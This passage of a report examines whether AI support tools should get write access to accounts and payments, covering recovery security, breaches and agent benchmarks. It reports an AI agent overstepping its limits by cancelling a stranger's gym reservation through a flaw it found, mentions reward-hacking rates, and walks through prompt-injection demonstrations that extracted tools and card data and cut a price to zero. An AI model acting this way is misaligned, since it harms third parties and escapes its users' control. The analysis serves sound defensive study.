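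The Instagram case is therefore weak evidence that attackers can talk a model out of its rules, but much stronger evidence that a large, technically capable company can give a support tool write access without making sure that code checks where a reset link goes. Opponents of write access can fairly reply that this mistake could not have occurred in an answer-only assistant. But the company would still need some way to reset passwords, and that could contain the same mistake, as GitLab found.

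### What the conversation added

The missing check was enough to cause the takeovers, but the chat interface probably made such a mistake easier to make and harder to notice. A tester can try wrong values in every field of a reset form. In a chat, a user can mention a new email address at any point and in any words, and the model may put it into a function call whose designers expected only the one already on the account. Code that checks every value in the call removes this difference, but developers who think of the model as part of their own software may not treat its output as untrusted input.

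Support assistants also get the cases that forms handle badly. People who can still read their old email can use the standard reset, so those who turn to an assistant are more likely to have lost their mailbox. The most useful thing the assistant can do for them is accept a new address. GitLab built its faulty option to meet the same need. Meta said that real owners may be among the 20,225, which suggests that the flaw may even have let a few of them back in. Once Meta repairs the check, owners who have lost their old mailbox will need another way to prove ownership.

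Honest and dishonest requests also look alike in a chat log, since an attacker and the account's real owner could both write "I lost my old email, please use this one." A company looking for misuse would need other signals, such as many requests for valuable usernames or a sudden rise in resets to unfamiliar addresses. Meta had promoted an AI system for spotting suspicious combinations of changes, but the misuse continued for six weeks. The attackers disguised their locations, which may have removed one of the signals the system relied on.

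Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots have the same eagerness to help that lets attackers trick human support staff. That is a reason to expect more such attacks, but we cannot tell from the Instagram case whether employees would have done better. An employee using the same faulty software might have questioned some of the requests. A support desk probably would not have handled them as quickly, but a web form would have.

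### An impostor in the workplace chat

ServiceNow normally limits an AI agent to the roles of the employee who invokes it, which is close to Hardy's remedy. This limit works only if the software identifies the employee correctly. In October 2025 the security firm AppOmni told ServiceNow that the software could misidentify the employee, and the flaw became public in January 2026.

ServiceNow lets employees reach its chatbot, Virtual Agent, from outside services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Aaron Costello of AppOmni found that the connections added for AI agents used the same secret credential at every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact any company's chatbot. The software then accepted an email address as proof of identity. A stranger who knew an administrator's email address could pose as that administrator without a password or second factor.

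AppOmni considered this impersonation alone a "relatively minimal" risk. An impostor might get a misleading message to help desk staff but could not see their replies. The danger came from an example AI agent that ServiceNow supplied with its AI software, which could create records in any database table. The agent could run through the chatbot's connection even if the customer had never made it available in a chat. In a demonstration, Costello had the agent create a user account and give it the administrator role.

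The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked the supposed administrator, and Costello could approve without seeing the question. Asking the requester to confirm can catch a misunderstanding, but it doesn't stop an impostor. Human approval could have helped here only if the question had reached the real administrator or another employee through a separate channel.

The case differs from Hardy's because the agent used the administrator's authority, rather than special authority of its own, for a person whom the software had wrongly identified. The AI agent extended that person's reach by turning a one-way message into a change in the company's list of users. As Costello told TechInformed, the more powerful a company's agents are, the more an attacker can do. Costello also warned that the conversation logs do not show whether the person who started a chat was an impostor.

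AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow systems, called this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. ServiceNow described it more narrowly in the flaw's public record, CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), saying that an impostor could do whatever the impersonated user was entitled to do. It still scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and classed the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges. ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after AppOmni's report by replacing the shared credential and removing the agent. An entry that CISA added to the record in mid-January lists no known exploitation, so this case, unlike the Instagram one, shows only what an attacker could have done.

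### A thousand-dollar trip for nothing

The payment case is also a demonstration. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that the security firm's researchers built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making AI agents without programming. They gave it invented customers and card numbers and let it create, look up and edit bookings without an employee. Its written instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking, according to SecurityBrief.

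The researchers used prompt injection to make the agent list its tools, which it had refused to do when they asked directly. They then got other customers' card details without injection, by requesting several bookings by number. They had given the agent a tool that fetched one booking at a time, expecting this to keep customers from seeing more than one, but the agent ran it several times.

Finally, they used another injection to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to zero. They had provided the editing tool so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests, but it could edit the whole booking record, so the injection could get the model to change the price too. Tenable advises companies to restrict such tools to particular fields, even if that means splitting up the stored data. That restriction would have prevented the price change.

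Tenable sells security products and built the agent it tested, so its test cannot show how often real booking agents have this weakness. No money changed hands, and a travel company's billing software might reject a free trip. But the agent could not issue refunds or send payments, so a company reviewing its tools for payment risks could easily have overlooked a tool labeled for editing bookings. If the company honors the new price, it loses 1,000 dollars, the same as if it had refunded the trip in full.

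## How a support tool can know who is asking

If code had sent reset links only to the address on file, the Instagram takeovers would have failed, but an owner who had lost that mailbox would still have been locked out. Suppose an owner and a thief both write to a support tool about the same account, and each says that they have a new phone, forgot the password and no longer use the old email address. A company normally tells them apart by who can log in, but here neither can. The thief can copy any story that works for the owner, and asking for more detail mostly favors whoever prepared better.

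The company needs evidence that account owners are much more likely to have than thieves. Suppose 10,000 people ask to recover an account in a month, and 100 of them are thieves. The table compares three checks, using invented pass rates.

| Check | Owners who pass | Thieves who pass | Owners turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to the address on file | 90%, or 8,910 | 1%, or 1 | 990 |
| Date of birth | 99%, or 9,801 | 60%, or 60 | 99 |
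| Code sent to an address the requester has just supplied | 100%, or 9,900 | 100%, or 100 | 0 |

The last check is useless because everyone passes it. Choosing between the other two is harder, because the one that stops almost every thief also turns away ten times as many owners as the other does. A company that advertises fast account recovery will be tempted to choose the weaker check.

### What each kind of evidence shows

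| Evidence | What it establishes | How a thief could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to an address on file | The requester can read that mailbox or phone, or got the code from someone who can | Break into the mailbox, hijack the phone number, or trick the owner into reading out the code |
| Code sent to a new address | The requester can read the new address | Use their own address |
| Familiar location | The connection seems to come from a usual place | Route it through a computer near the owner |
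| Personal facts | The requester knows them | Look them up or buy stolen records |
| Selfie video | The video shows a face like the one on record | Submit a generated or recorded video |
| Registered device | The requester controls the device | Steal it or infect it |
| Passkey | The requester can use a secret key made for this account | Steal an unlocked device, or break into the account that backs up the key |

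The same software can send both kinds of code in identical messages. The only difference is whether the address was on file before the conversation began.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The company stores one, and the customer's device keeps the other secret. To log the customer in, the company's code sends the device a random number, the device signs it with the secret key, and the code checks the signature with the matching key. The device signs only for the website that the key belongs to, so a thief can't trick the owner into reading out the answer over the phone. The exchange also happens outside the conversation with the support tool, so the model doesn't have to judge who the customer is. However, many passkeys sync between devices through an account with a company such as Apple or Google. A thief who gets into that account may get the passkeys too, so the first company's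 security may depend on the other company's account recovery.

Location is much weaker evidence of who is asking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies, treats it only as a possible warning sign. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) lists location, typing rhythm and browser settings among the things a service may monitor for fraud after someone has logged in. A service has good reason to ask for more proof when the location is unfamiliar. But a familiar location is a poor reason to ask for less, because attackers can fake it, as they did on Instagram.

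Personal facts become weaker proof of identity whenever a company leaks its records. A customer can't change a leaked date of birth the way they can change a password.

### Imitated faces and voices

A face isn't a secret either, and someone with a popular Instagram account may have posted hundreds of pictures of theirs. A selfie video used to be fairly good evidence of identity because few thieves could make a stranger's face turn and blink on request. AI video generators have made that much easier, and some of the Instagram attackers reportedly used them.

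A selfie check has to establish that the face matches the one on record and that a live person is in front of the camera. Generated video makes both harder to establish. Many accounts also have no reliable face on record. A shop's Instagram page may show only its products, and a personal page may show several people. Matching a video to those people's pictures would show only that the requester looks like one of them.

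NIST warns that an attacker may copy a physical trait or benefit from a false match. For the best-protected accounts, whose owners proved their identity in person, NIST requires comparing the person making the request with a face, fingerprint or similar record that staff collected at that meeting. A thief can still try to imitate the owner's face, but the company at least knows that the stored record belongs to the owner.

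Replacing the AI tool with a person on the phone would not avoid the problem of imitated voices. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so an employee who resets a password because the caller sounds like a colleague could be fooled too.

### The recovery rules in the NIST standard

Private companies do not have to follow NIST's guidelines, but they offer a detailed answer to what a locked-out person should have to show. NIST recognizes four general methods of recovery:

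- **A saved code.** The company gives the customer a long random code at sign-up, to print or write down. It works once, and the company then issues a new one.
- **An issued code.** The company sends a code of at least six digits to a recovery address on file. It expires within 10 minutes if sent by text message or voice call, and within 24 hours if sent by email.
- **A recovery contact.** The company sends the code to a friend or relative whom the customer named in advance. The code can last a day longer, so that the contact has time to pass it on.
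- **Repeated identity proofing.** The customer again goes through the checks, such as showing an identity document, that they passed when they opened the account.

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief with five guesses has a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting into a given account. But a thief who makes five guesses on each of 200,000 accounts can expect to get into one of them. NIST requires services to limit the number of attempts, but a company also has to watch for guesses spread over many accounts, since each account may get only a few.

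How much proof a customer needs depends on how well they had protected the account. If it had only a password and the company never verified the owner's identity, one code is enough. If it had two-factor authentication, the customer needs two codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus a factor that still works. Someone who has lost only their phone can therefore combine an emailed code with their password, but if they have also lost the password, they need a second code obtained another way. If the company verified their identity in the past, they can repeat that check instead. A support tool that removed the second factor for anyone who could read the account's email would break this rule.

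NIST also allows a company to add its own method, such as having the owner talk to one of its agents, if it analyzes and documents the risk. But the requirements for particular accounts leave little room for such a method. If the company never verified the owner's identity, the owner must still produce one of the three kinds of code, so a convincing story is not enough for either an employee or a model to grant access.

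An AI support tool with level 5 access could still be useful under these rules. It could ask what the customer still has, explain what a saved code looks like and where people tend to keep one, and have an issued code sent. Ordinary software would then check the evidence and decide whether it was sufficient.

Some services accept that owners who lose every way to prove their identity will never get back in. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, gives Reddit as an example. A Reddit user who has lost the password, the backup codes and the second-factor devices loses the account for good. IDPro's article argues that whether this is the right policy depends on the threats a service faces.

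Losing a forum account may be tolerable, but a bank can't keep someone's savings because they lost their phone. Banks usually verify identity when they open an account, so they can do it again. An employer can ask a locked-out worker to come to an office. An impostor could still bring a forged document, but IDPro points out that this is much harder to repeat on a large scale than an online attack. Social networks have the hardest problem, because their accounts can be worth a great deal to the owners, and the companies often never verified who those owners were.

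### Why changing a recovery address is different

After most mistaken edits, the company can still recognize the customer. If a support tool enters the wrong delivery address, a parcel goes astray, but the customer can log in and correct the address. If the tool pays a refund it shouldn't have, the company loses that amount. But if a thief replaces the recovery address, the company will treat the thief as the account's owner. The next reset code will go to the thief, and even a careful employee who later asks for a code sent to the address on file will accept the thief and turn away the owner.

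The nearest equivalent to a recovery address in a payment system is the bank account that receives someone's wages or sales income. A thief who replaces it can redirect every later payment until somebody notices, even though each payment is processed correctly. The victim can still log in, see the wrong account number and complain as a recognized customer, whereas someone who has lost the recovery address may have no recognized way to complain. In the worst case, a thief takes over the login and then changes the bank details as the apparent owner.

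NIST requires a company to confirm a new recovery address by sending it a code that the customer must then enter. When the owner has already logged in, this step catches typing errors and shows that the address works. During recovery, as on Instagram, the same step does not establish who owns the account.

NIST specifies how strongly a customer must authenticate before adding a new way to log in, such as a phone or a passkey. A customer who has two-factor authentication must usually use both factors to add another equally strong method. Otherwise, a thief with only the password could register a phone and get past the second factor.

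The company must also tell the account owner when someone recovers the account or adds a login method. NIST requires it to support at least two notification addresses and to send the warning to every electronic address on file, with instructions for reporting a change the owner did not make. If the only electronic address on file is the one that received the recovery code, the company must also send a letter to any postal address on file, because a thief who had taken over the mailbox could delete the warning. If a thief asks a support tool to replace an address and the tool sends the warning after the change, only the thief will receive it. Some services also delay the change so that the owner has time to object.

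### Clorox and the help desk that didn't ask

Human support desks have failed at the same task. In July 2025, the cleaning-products company Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its employee help desk, over an August 2023 cyberattack. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the alleged calls. A hacker posing as an employee asked for a new password for Okta, Clorox's login service. When the agent asked the caller to connect to the company network first, the hacker said they had no password for that either, and the agent reset both passwords.

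The hacker then said the second factor wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. In further calls the same day, the help desk reset the second factor and the Okta login again. It also changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes, which is the workplace equivalent of replacing a recovery address. The hacker used this access to identify an employee in IT security and took over that person's account in the same way.

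Clorox says nobody ever verified the caller's identity. Its procedure required agents to use a verification tool called MyID or, if that was unavailable, to ask for the employee's username and manager's name. The agents were also supposed to email the employee and the manager after a reset, and Clorox says they did not. The partial transcripts that Insurance Journal (2025) describes support this account, but they come from Clorox's own complaint.

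The backup procedure might not have stopped the attack even if the agents had followed it. An outsider can often find a manager's name on a professional networking site, and usernames often follow a pattern. The emails could have been more useful, because the real employee would have known they hadn't asked for a reset.

Clorox says the attack cost it $380 million and is seeking that amount plus punitive damages from Cognizant. It attributes $49 million to repairs and hundreds of millions more to lost business. It had recovered $100 million from insurers by the time it sued. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that Clorox's own "inept" security was to blame for the damage.

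No court has decided who is right in Clorox's suit against Cognizant. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case continue, according to Atkins (2026) in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The ruling concerned only whether Clorox's allegations, if true, could support its claims. The law firm Hunton notes in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the judge treated password resets and control of second factors as critical security functions, not minor office tasks.

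### Marks and Spencer and the caller who had the details

The 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer seems to have involved a better-prepared impostor. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the company's chairman, Archie Norman, said that the attackers got in on April 17 through "sophisticated impersonation". He said they appeared as a particular person "with their details", rather than just asking someone to change a password. He added that the point of entry also involved a third party, which he did not name.

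According to a commentary published by King's College London, the attackers "seem" to have persuaded a contractor's support desk to reset an administrator's password. This fits Norman's evidence but goes further, since he did not say that a help desk had reset a password. If that is what happened, the case shows that personal facts are weak proof of identity when the attacker has done some research, because an agent who asked every question on the list would have heard the right answers.

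Marks and Spencer discovered the attack two days after the break-in and shut down many of its systems to contain it. It estimated it would lose 300 million pounds of profit before insurance and other savings, about a third of the 870 million it had earned the year before. Norman told the committee that each week without online sales had cost roughly 10 million pounds in profit. He declined to say whether the company had paid a ransom. The company expected its insurance claim to take about 18 months. Slides from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man list four arrests in July 2025, but these don't establish who made the call or how the attackers got in.

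### Coinbase and the workers who took bribes

Attackers bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customer records from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, then used the records to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their money. Fortune (2025) reported that they also demanded 20 million dollars from Coinbase, which refused to pay. The breach affected 69,461 people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications*.

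Coinbase first estimated the cost at 180 million to 400 million dollars. In its annual report, Coinbase (2026) disclosed that it paid 311.2 million in 2025 to reimburse customers and cover direct legal costs. Unlike Clorox's 380 million, this money was actually paid. It averages about 4,480 dollars per person affected, although many of them presumably never sent the thieves any money.

Coinbase has acknowledged the basic facts, but the scale of the bribery is in dispute. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* blames "a small number of individuals" at its overseas support sites. A customer lawsuit against TaskUs, the contractor that employed some of them, alleges a much larger scheme at a service center in Indore, India. According to Fortune (2025), the suit claims that workers recruited one another from September 2024 to January 2025, that team leaders and managers took part, and that one worker's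 phone held data on more than 10,000 customers.

Police in India arrested a former support agent in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). A federal judge in New York dismissed some of the claims against TaskUs in July 2026, according to Perera's *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (2026).

The workers misused their access to read customer records. They did not reset passwords or move funds, and Coinbase says no passwords or private keys leaked. A company that let its AI tool read records freely but banned it from changing them would still face this kind of loss. The theft also made later identity checks less reliable. According to the lawsuit, the stolen data included Social Security numbers and bank account details, the kind of facts support desks ask callers to confirm.

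### Are people safer than machines?

People who favor giving AI tools write access can cite these cases as evidence that human staff get fooled and bribed too. That is a good answer to anyone who assumes a human help desk is safe, but it doesn't show that an AI tool would do better, and AI tools fail in a different way.

An AI tool with a faulty identity check repeats the same mistake for every attacker who finds the flaw. Suppose employees wrongly approve 5 percent of impostors, and a gang can make 1,000 calls before the company notices. The gang would get into 50 accounts. If an AI tool handled those calls instead, the gang would get into all 1,000 accounts if the check were faulty and none if it were sound. On these numbers, the tool would let the gang into fewer accounts on average than employees would, as long as the chance of a faulty check is below 5 percent.

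But chats cost the gang much less than phone calls, and it can run many at once. If it could make 20,000 attempts before anyone noticed, the chance of a fault would have to be below 0.25 percent for the tool to be safer. The figures are invented, but they show that noticing an attack early can matter as much as getting the check right.

As with GitLab's reset form, this can happen without a language model. In 2021, thieves got past Coinbase's procedure for recovering accounts by text message and emptied customers' accounts. Coinbase (2021) told the victims that it had changed the procedure and would repay the full value of what they had lost.

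The argument from scale is stronger for consumer services than for workplaces. On Instagram, the harm grew with the number of accounts that attackers entered. At Clorox, attackers allegedly needed only two accounts to shut down the company's network, so an employer gains little from the fact that people make mistakes more slowly than AI tools. People can also repeat a mistake quickly. By Clorox's account, the same help desk approved several improper requests in one day.

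An AI support tool can't take a bribe, which is an advantage over a support center with hundreds of workers. But a criminal can still bribe the people who write its rules and control its settings. The company has fewer people to watch, though each of them can do more damage. A badly restricted tool can also give criminals for free what they would otherwise have to bribe an employee to get. For example, Tenable's test agent revealed other customers' card details on request.

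A company can hold an AI support tool to a fixed identity check, which is the strongest argument for using one, but only if the server enforces the check. The server can enforce the same check on human employees. Clorox had a verification tool, MyID, but says support agents could reset a password without using it. If the reset software had required the caller to pass the MyID check first, neither a human agent nor an AI model could have skipped it.

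With such a check in place, it matters much less whether the customer talks to a person or a machine. It matters most when someone cannot pass any fixed check and asks for an exception. An employee may notice that a caller sounds rehearsed, or may give in to one who is crying. A model doesn't get tired, but an attacker can keep rewording the same request until a version works.

Known breaches can't show whether staff or AI tools handle exceptions better, because they leave out the impostors whom staff turned away. In a fair test, researchers would send the same trained impostors to both, with the same stories and stolen personal information, along with real account owners who had lost their usual proof of identity. The researchers would have to count the owners turned away as well as the impostors let in, because a support desk could keep out every impostor by refusing everyone.

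## How often the model makes a wrong change, with and without an attacker

Even when a server enforces the identity check, the model still makes decisions that end up in a company's records, such as how much to refund for a broken lamp. It can get these wrong when the customer is honest, and researchers have built tests to measure how often that happens.

### A shop with 500 invented customers

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the best-known of these tests, simulates a small online shop and a small airline, each with a database, a written policy and a set of tools. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The model under test has seven tools that change the shop's records, for instance by canceling an order, accepting a return or replacing a customer's address. A second language model plays the customer, following a description the first model cannot see.

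One simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, Davis wants whichever saves more money. The conversation can go many ways, but the database has only one correct final state, in which the 54.04-dollar bottle is returned and nothing else has changed. Ordinary code compares the database with that state and checks that the model told Davis the right amounts.

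This is close to the strictest meaning of "resolved", but a model can still pass while breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues point out that it could file the return without first getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

Code enforces some of the shop's and airline's rules. If the model enters a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. The model has to apply other rules itself. The airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the model enters.

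The best model in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61 percent of the shop tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks. The researchers examined 36 of its failures in the shop. In just over half, the model put a wrong value into a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it took the wrong kind of action. For example, the shop allows only one exchange per order, but the model exchanged one item immediately, so the customer could not exchange the second. In the rest, it did only part of the job, such as correcting the address on one order when several were wrong.

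Yao and colleagues also tested the model without the written policy. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell by only about 4 points, so it probably relied mostly on common sense there. Its score on the airline tasks, which have more arbitrary rules, fell from 33 to 11 percent. A company with unusual refund rules should therefore test its own tool rather than rely on a score from a shop with ordinary ones.

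### Scores in 2026

Models have become much better at these tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* in August 2026, completing 91.9 percent of the shop tasks. Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* lists two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Step-3.5-Flash, at 89.7 and 88.2 percent on the test's successor. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the successor adds a telecom company whose customers must carry out some steps themselves, and it includes tasks where the right outcome is a refusal.

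These scores depend heavily on the setup. Steel lists GLM-5 at only 63.2 percent overall when GPT-5.2 plays the customer. A vendor's score therefore means little unless the vendor also specifies the test version, the tasks and the simulated customer.

The test also has faults. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts it to Japanese, reports that some tasks are still impossible or have no single correct outcome, and that the usual way of combining scores overstates some models' performance. In December 2025, Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one set of results because the model's worked examples had come from the test. Princeton now also publishes results on a cleaned set of airline tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Because some failures may be caused by faulty tasks, a model that scores 92 percent may make somewhat fewer real mistakes than 8 in 100.

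Real customers may also be less clear about what they want than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses 165 of the shop and airline tasks to study how simulated customers differ from people.

In the shop test, the model gets the whole policy at the start. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) describes a harder test, set in a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The model must find the right document before it can act, and it learns of some tools only by reading about them in the documents. According to *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), the best model in the original study, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 percent of the tasks. When the researchers gave the models the right documents, the best score was 39.7 percent, by Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked third in AnotherWrapper's table for the shop test.

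Developers have released much stronger models since those bank results, so a company could get better scores in December 2026. The difference between the shop and the bank will probably change less. A company can reduce mistakes by simplifying its rules, whichever model it uses.

### The same request eight times

An average score doesn't show whether a tool would handle the same request correctly every time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If each attempt has a 95 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95^8, or about 66 percent. So if eight customers bring such a tool the same problem, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one of them.

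Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task several times. Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 8 trials. There are 28 ways to pick two of the 8 trials, and both trials are successes in 15 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54 percent. In general, with c successes in n trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n trials.

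GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was just under 25 percent. If the model had had the same 61 percent chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2 percent. It must therefore have succeeded at some tasks almost every time and failed others repeatedly. Newer models show the same pattern. In CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which ranks models as assistants in cars, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67 percent on single attempts and succeeded on all three attempts at 58 percent of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 30 percent.

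Whether a tool's mistakes are random or predictable matters when a company decides what to let the tool do. One tool might fail on a random 5 percent of requests, while another always fails on the same 5 percent, such as refunds for orders paid partly by gift card. Each makes 50,000 mistakes per million requests. The company can find the gift card problem in testing and send those refunds to employees, but it can't do the same for random mistakes. However, a dishonest customer can also find a predictable weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

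### Wrong refunds per million requests

A model can fail a test task without making a wrong payment, for example by refusing a valid return or forgetting to give a tracking number. To decide whether a tool should pay refunds, a company needs to know how often the tool pays one it shouldn't. The table shows what different rates of wrong refunds would cost with a million requests and an average refund of 60 dollars.

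| Requests on which the tool wrongly pays | Wrong refunds per million requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | $600,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | $6,000 |

If an employee costs $1.50 per refund, as in the earlier example, checking a million drafts costs $1.5 million, as much as 25,000 wrong refunds. The company saves money by skipping these checks as long as the tool's rate of wrong payments is less than 2.5 percentage points above the employees' rate.

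The best score in the shop was 91.9 percent, so about 8 percent of tasks failed. If one in four of those failures were a wrong payment, the rate would be 2 percent, which is just within the limit even if employees never made a mistake. The real share could easily be higher or lower. A company can measure it with little extra work by letting the tool draft refunds for a few weeks and counting how many its employees correct. The company can also use code to prevent some mistakes, such as a second refund for the same lamp.

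The calculation leaves out customers who should have received a refund and didn't, as well as false statements, which can cost the company money if a court holds it to them. It also assumes that the rate stays the same when people learn that the tool can pay them.

The same arithmetic doesn't apply to identity changes. If a tool wrongly replaced a recovery address in 0.01 percent of a million requests, 100 people could lose their accounts, and the company could not fix that by writing off 60 dollars for each.

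### A stranger on the gym's waiting list

An Australian case in August 2026 showed that a model can also make a change nobody asked for, though the AI was a customer's personal assistant, not a support tool. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reports that a man named Andrew was trying out OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act online, with Anthropic's Claude. He asked it to book a popular morning class at his gym, and it found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve places much further ahead than the gym allowed.

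Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class that week and asked about moving up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the assistant found that the software let any user cancel anyone else's reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation moved Andrew up to third. When he told it to put the person back, it apologized and said it couldn't. Andrew had it report the flaw to the software's maker.

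ASD (2026), the Australian government's cybersecurity agency, treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an AI system finds a shortcut that technically reaches a goal but conflicts with what the user wanted. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew asked the assistant to move him up, whereas NDTV and Tom's Hardware report that he only asked whether it was possible. If NDTV and Tom's Hardware are right, the assistant took a question as permission. Customers often ask support tools similar questions, and "Can I get a refund on this?" may be a request for a refund or only a question about whether one is available.

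The gym's software lacked the check, so a support tool connected to it could also have canceled a stranger's place. A company that lets customers' assistants or its own tool make changes has to assume the model will try operations no one planned for.

One case can't show how common this is. The security firm Gray Swan measured a related behavior called reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios, two recent Claude models 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. These rates show that the choice of model makes a very large difference, but they don't predict how often reward hacking would occur in refund requests, because the scenarios were meant to reveal it.

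### Why filters and training leave some risk

An attacker may also use prompt injection. In the December 2025 statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a box on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

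A language model doesn't separate instructions from untrusted text, because it reads both as one sequence. Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority, or mark the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to obey it. David C sees these methods as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C concludes, a model may be the wrong choice for it.

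Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, make a similar argument in terms of probability. An ordinary access check always gives the same answer to the same request, and engineers can sometimes prove that it will. A model that refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests is less secure, because an attacker can search for the 1 percent it allows. Some designs avoid this weakness because they block forbidden actions even if the model is deceived.

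### Customers who commit fraud

A dishonest customer can also lie, for example about a broken lamp, without using prompt injection. The original tau-bench doesn't focus on dishonest customers. Its shop tools find a customer's account by email address, or by name and postal code, which wouldn't stop anyone who knew the victim.

Other researchers have since added adversarial customers. PolicyGuide cites one such project, CRAFT (Nakash et al., 2025). *FraudBench* (2026) takes the bank from τ-Knowledge and adds fraudsters who adapt their approach. Its database has 125 fictional customers with accounts, cards, transactions and disputes. The model under test has 17 tools, some of which change contact details or PINs, raise spending limits, transfer money or credit an account.

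FraudBench treats identity verification as the most important step, because account takeovers depend on whether the model verifies the customer properly and refuses sensitive changes until it has. To verify a customer, the model checks two of four personal details and records the result. A thief may have stolen those details, so the model could follow the procedure perfectly and still hand over the account. Such a test would show a bank how well a model follows its identity check, but the bank would have to find out separately whether the check keeps thieves out.

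### Contests and system cards

The largest measurements of prompt injection come from public contests. In one three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made more than 240,000 attempts to hijack AI models, and more than 8,000 attempts (about 3 percent) succeeded. An attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final reply met further conditions, such as hiding what it had done. A customer or employee reading such a reply might see nothing wrong.

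Developers use similar attacks to test new models and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. TechFeed describes Anthropic's current test, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The test has 28 scenarios in which a model writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen, and 1,130 attacks that each work in many of those scenarios.

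Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports results for several models from the summer of 2026. A single attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of cases. Given up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0 percent of cases against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this test.

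TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when an attacker typed directly into the chat, but more when the attack arrived through tools or outside content. A support tool that reads only chat messages is therefore less exposed than one that also reads emails, attachments and notes on old orders. This matters especially for an employee's tool that summarizes messages from outsiders, because it may be acting with that employee's permissions.

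In early December 2026, Gray Swan published independent results for newer models. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Attackers succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which companies can download and run themselves. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7 percent success rate against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another downloadable model.

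Even for one model, attackers' success rate varies greatly with the task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt had a 17.8 percent chance of success. VentureBeat also reports that safeguards around the later Opus 4.8 cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03 to 2.09 percent in another coding test. A support tool with a few narrow functions may be closer to the restricted environment than to the computer screen, but a company would have to attack its own tool to find out.

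### When the attacker can try again

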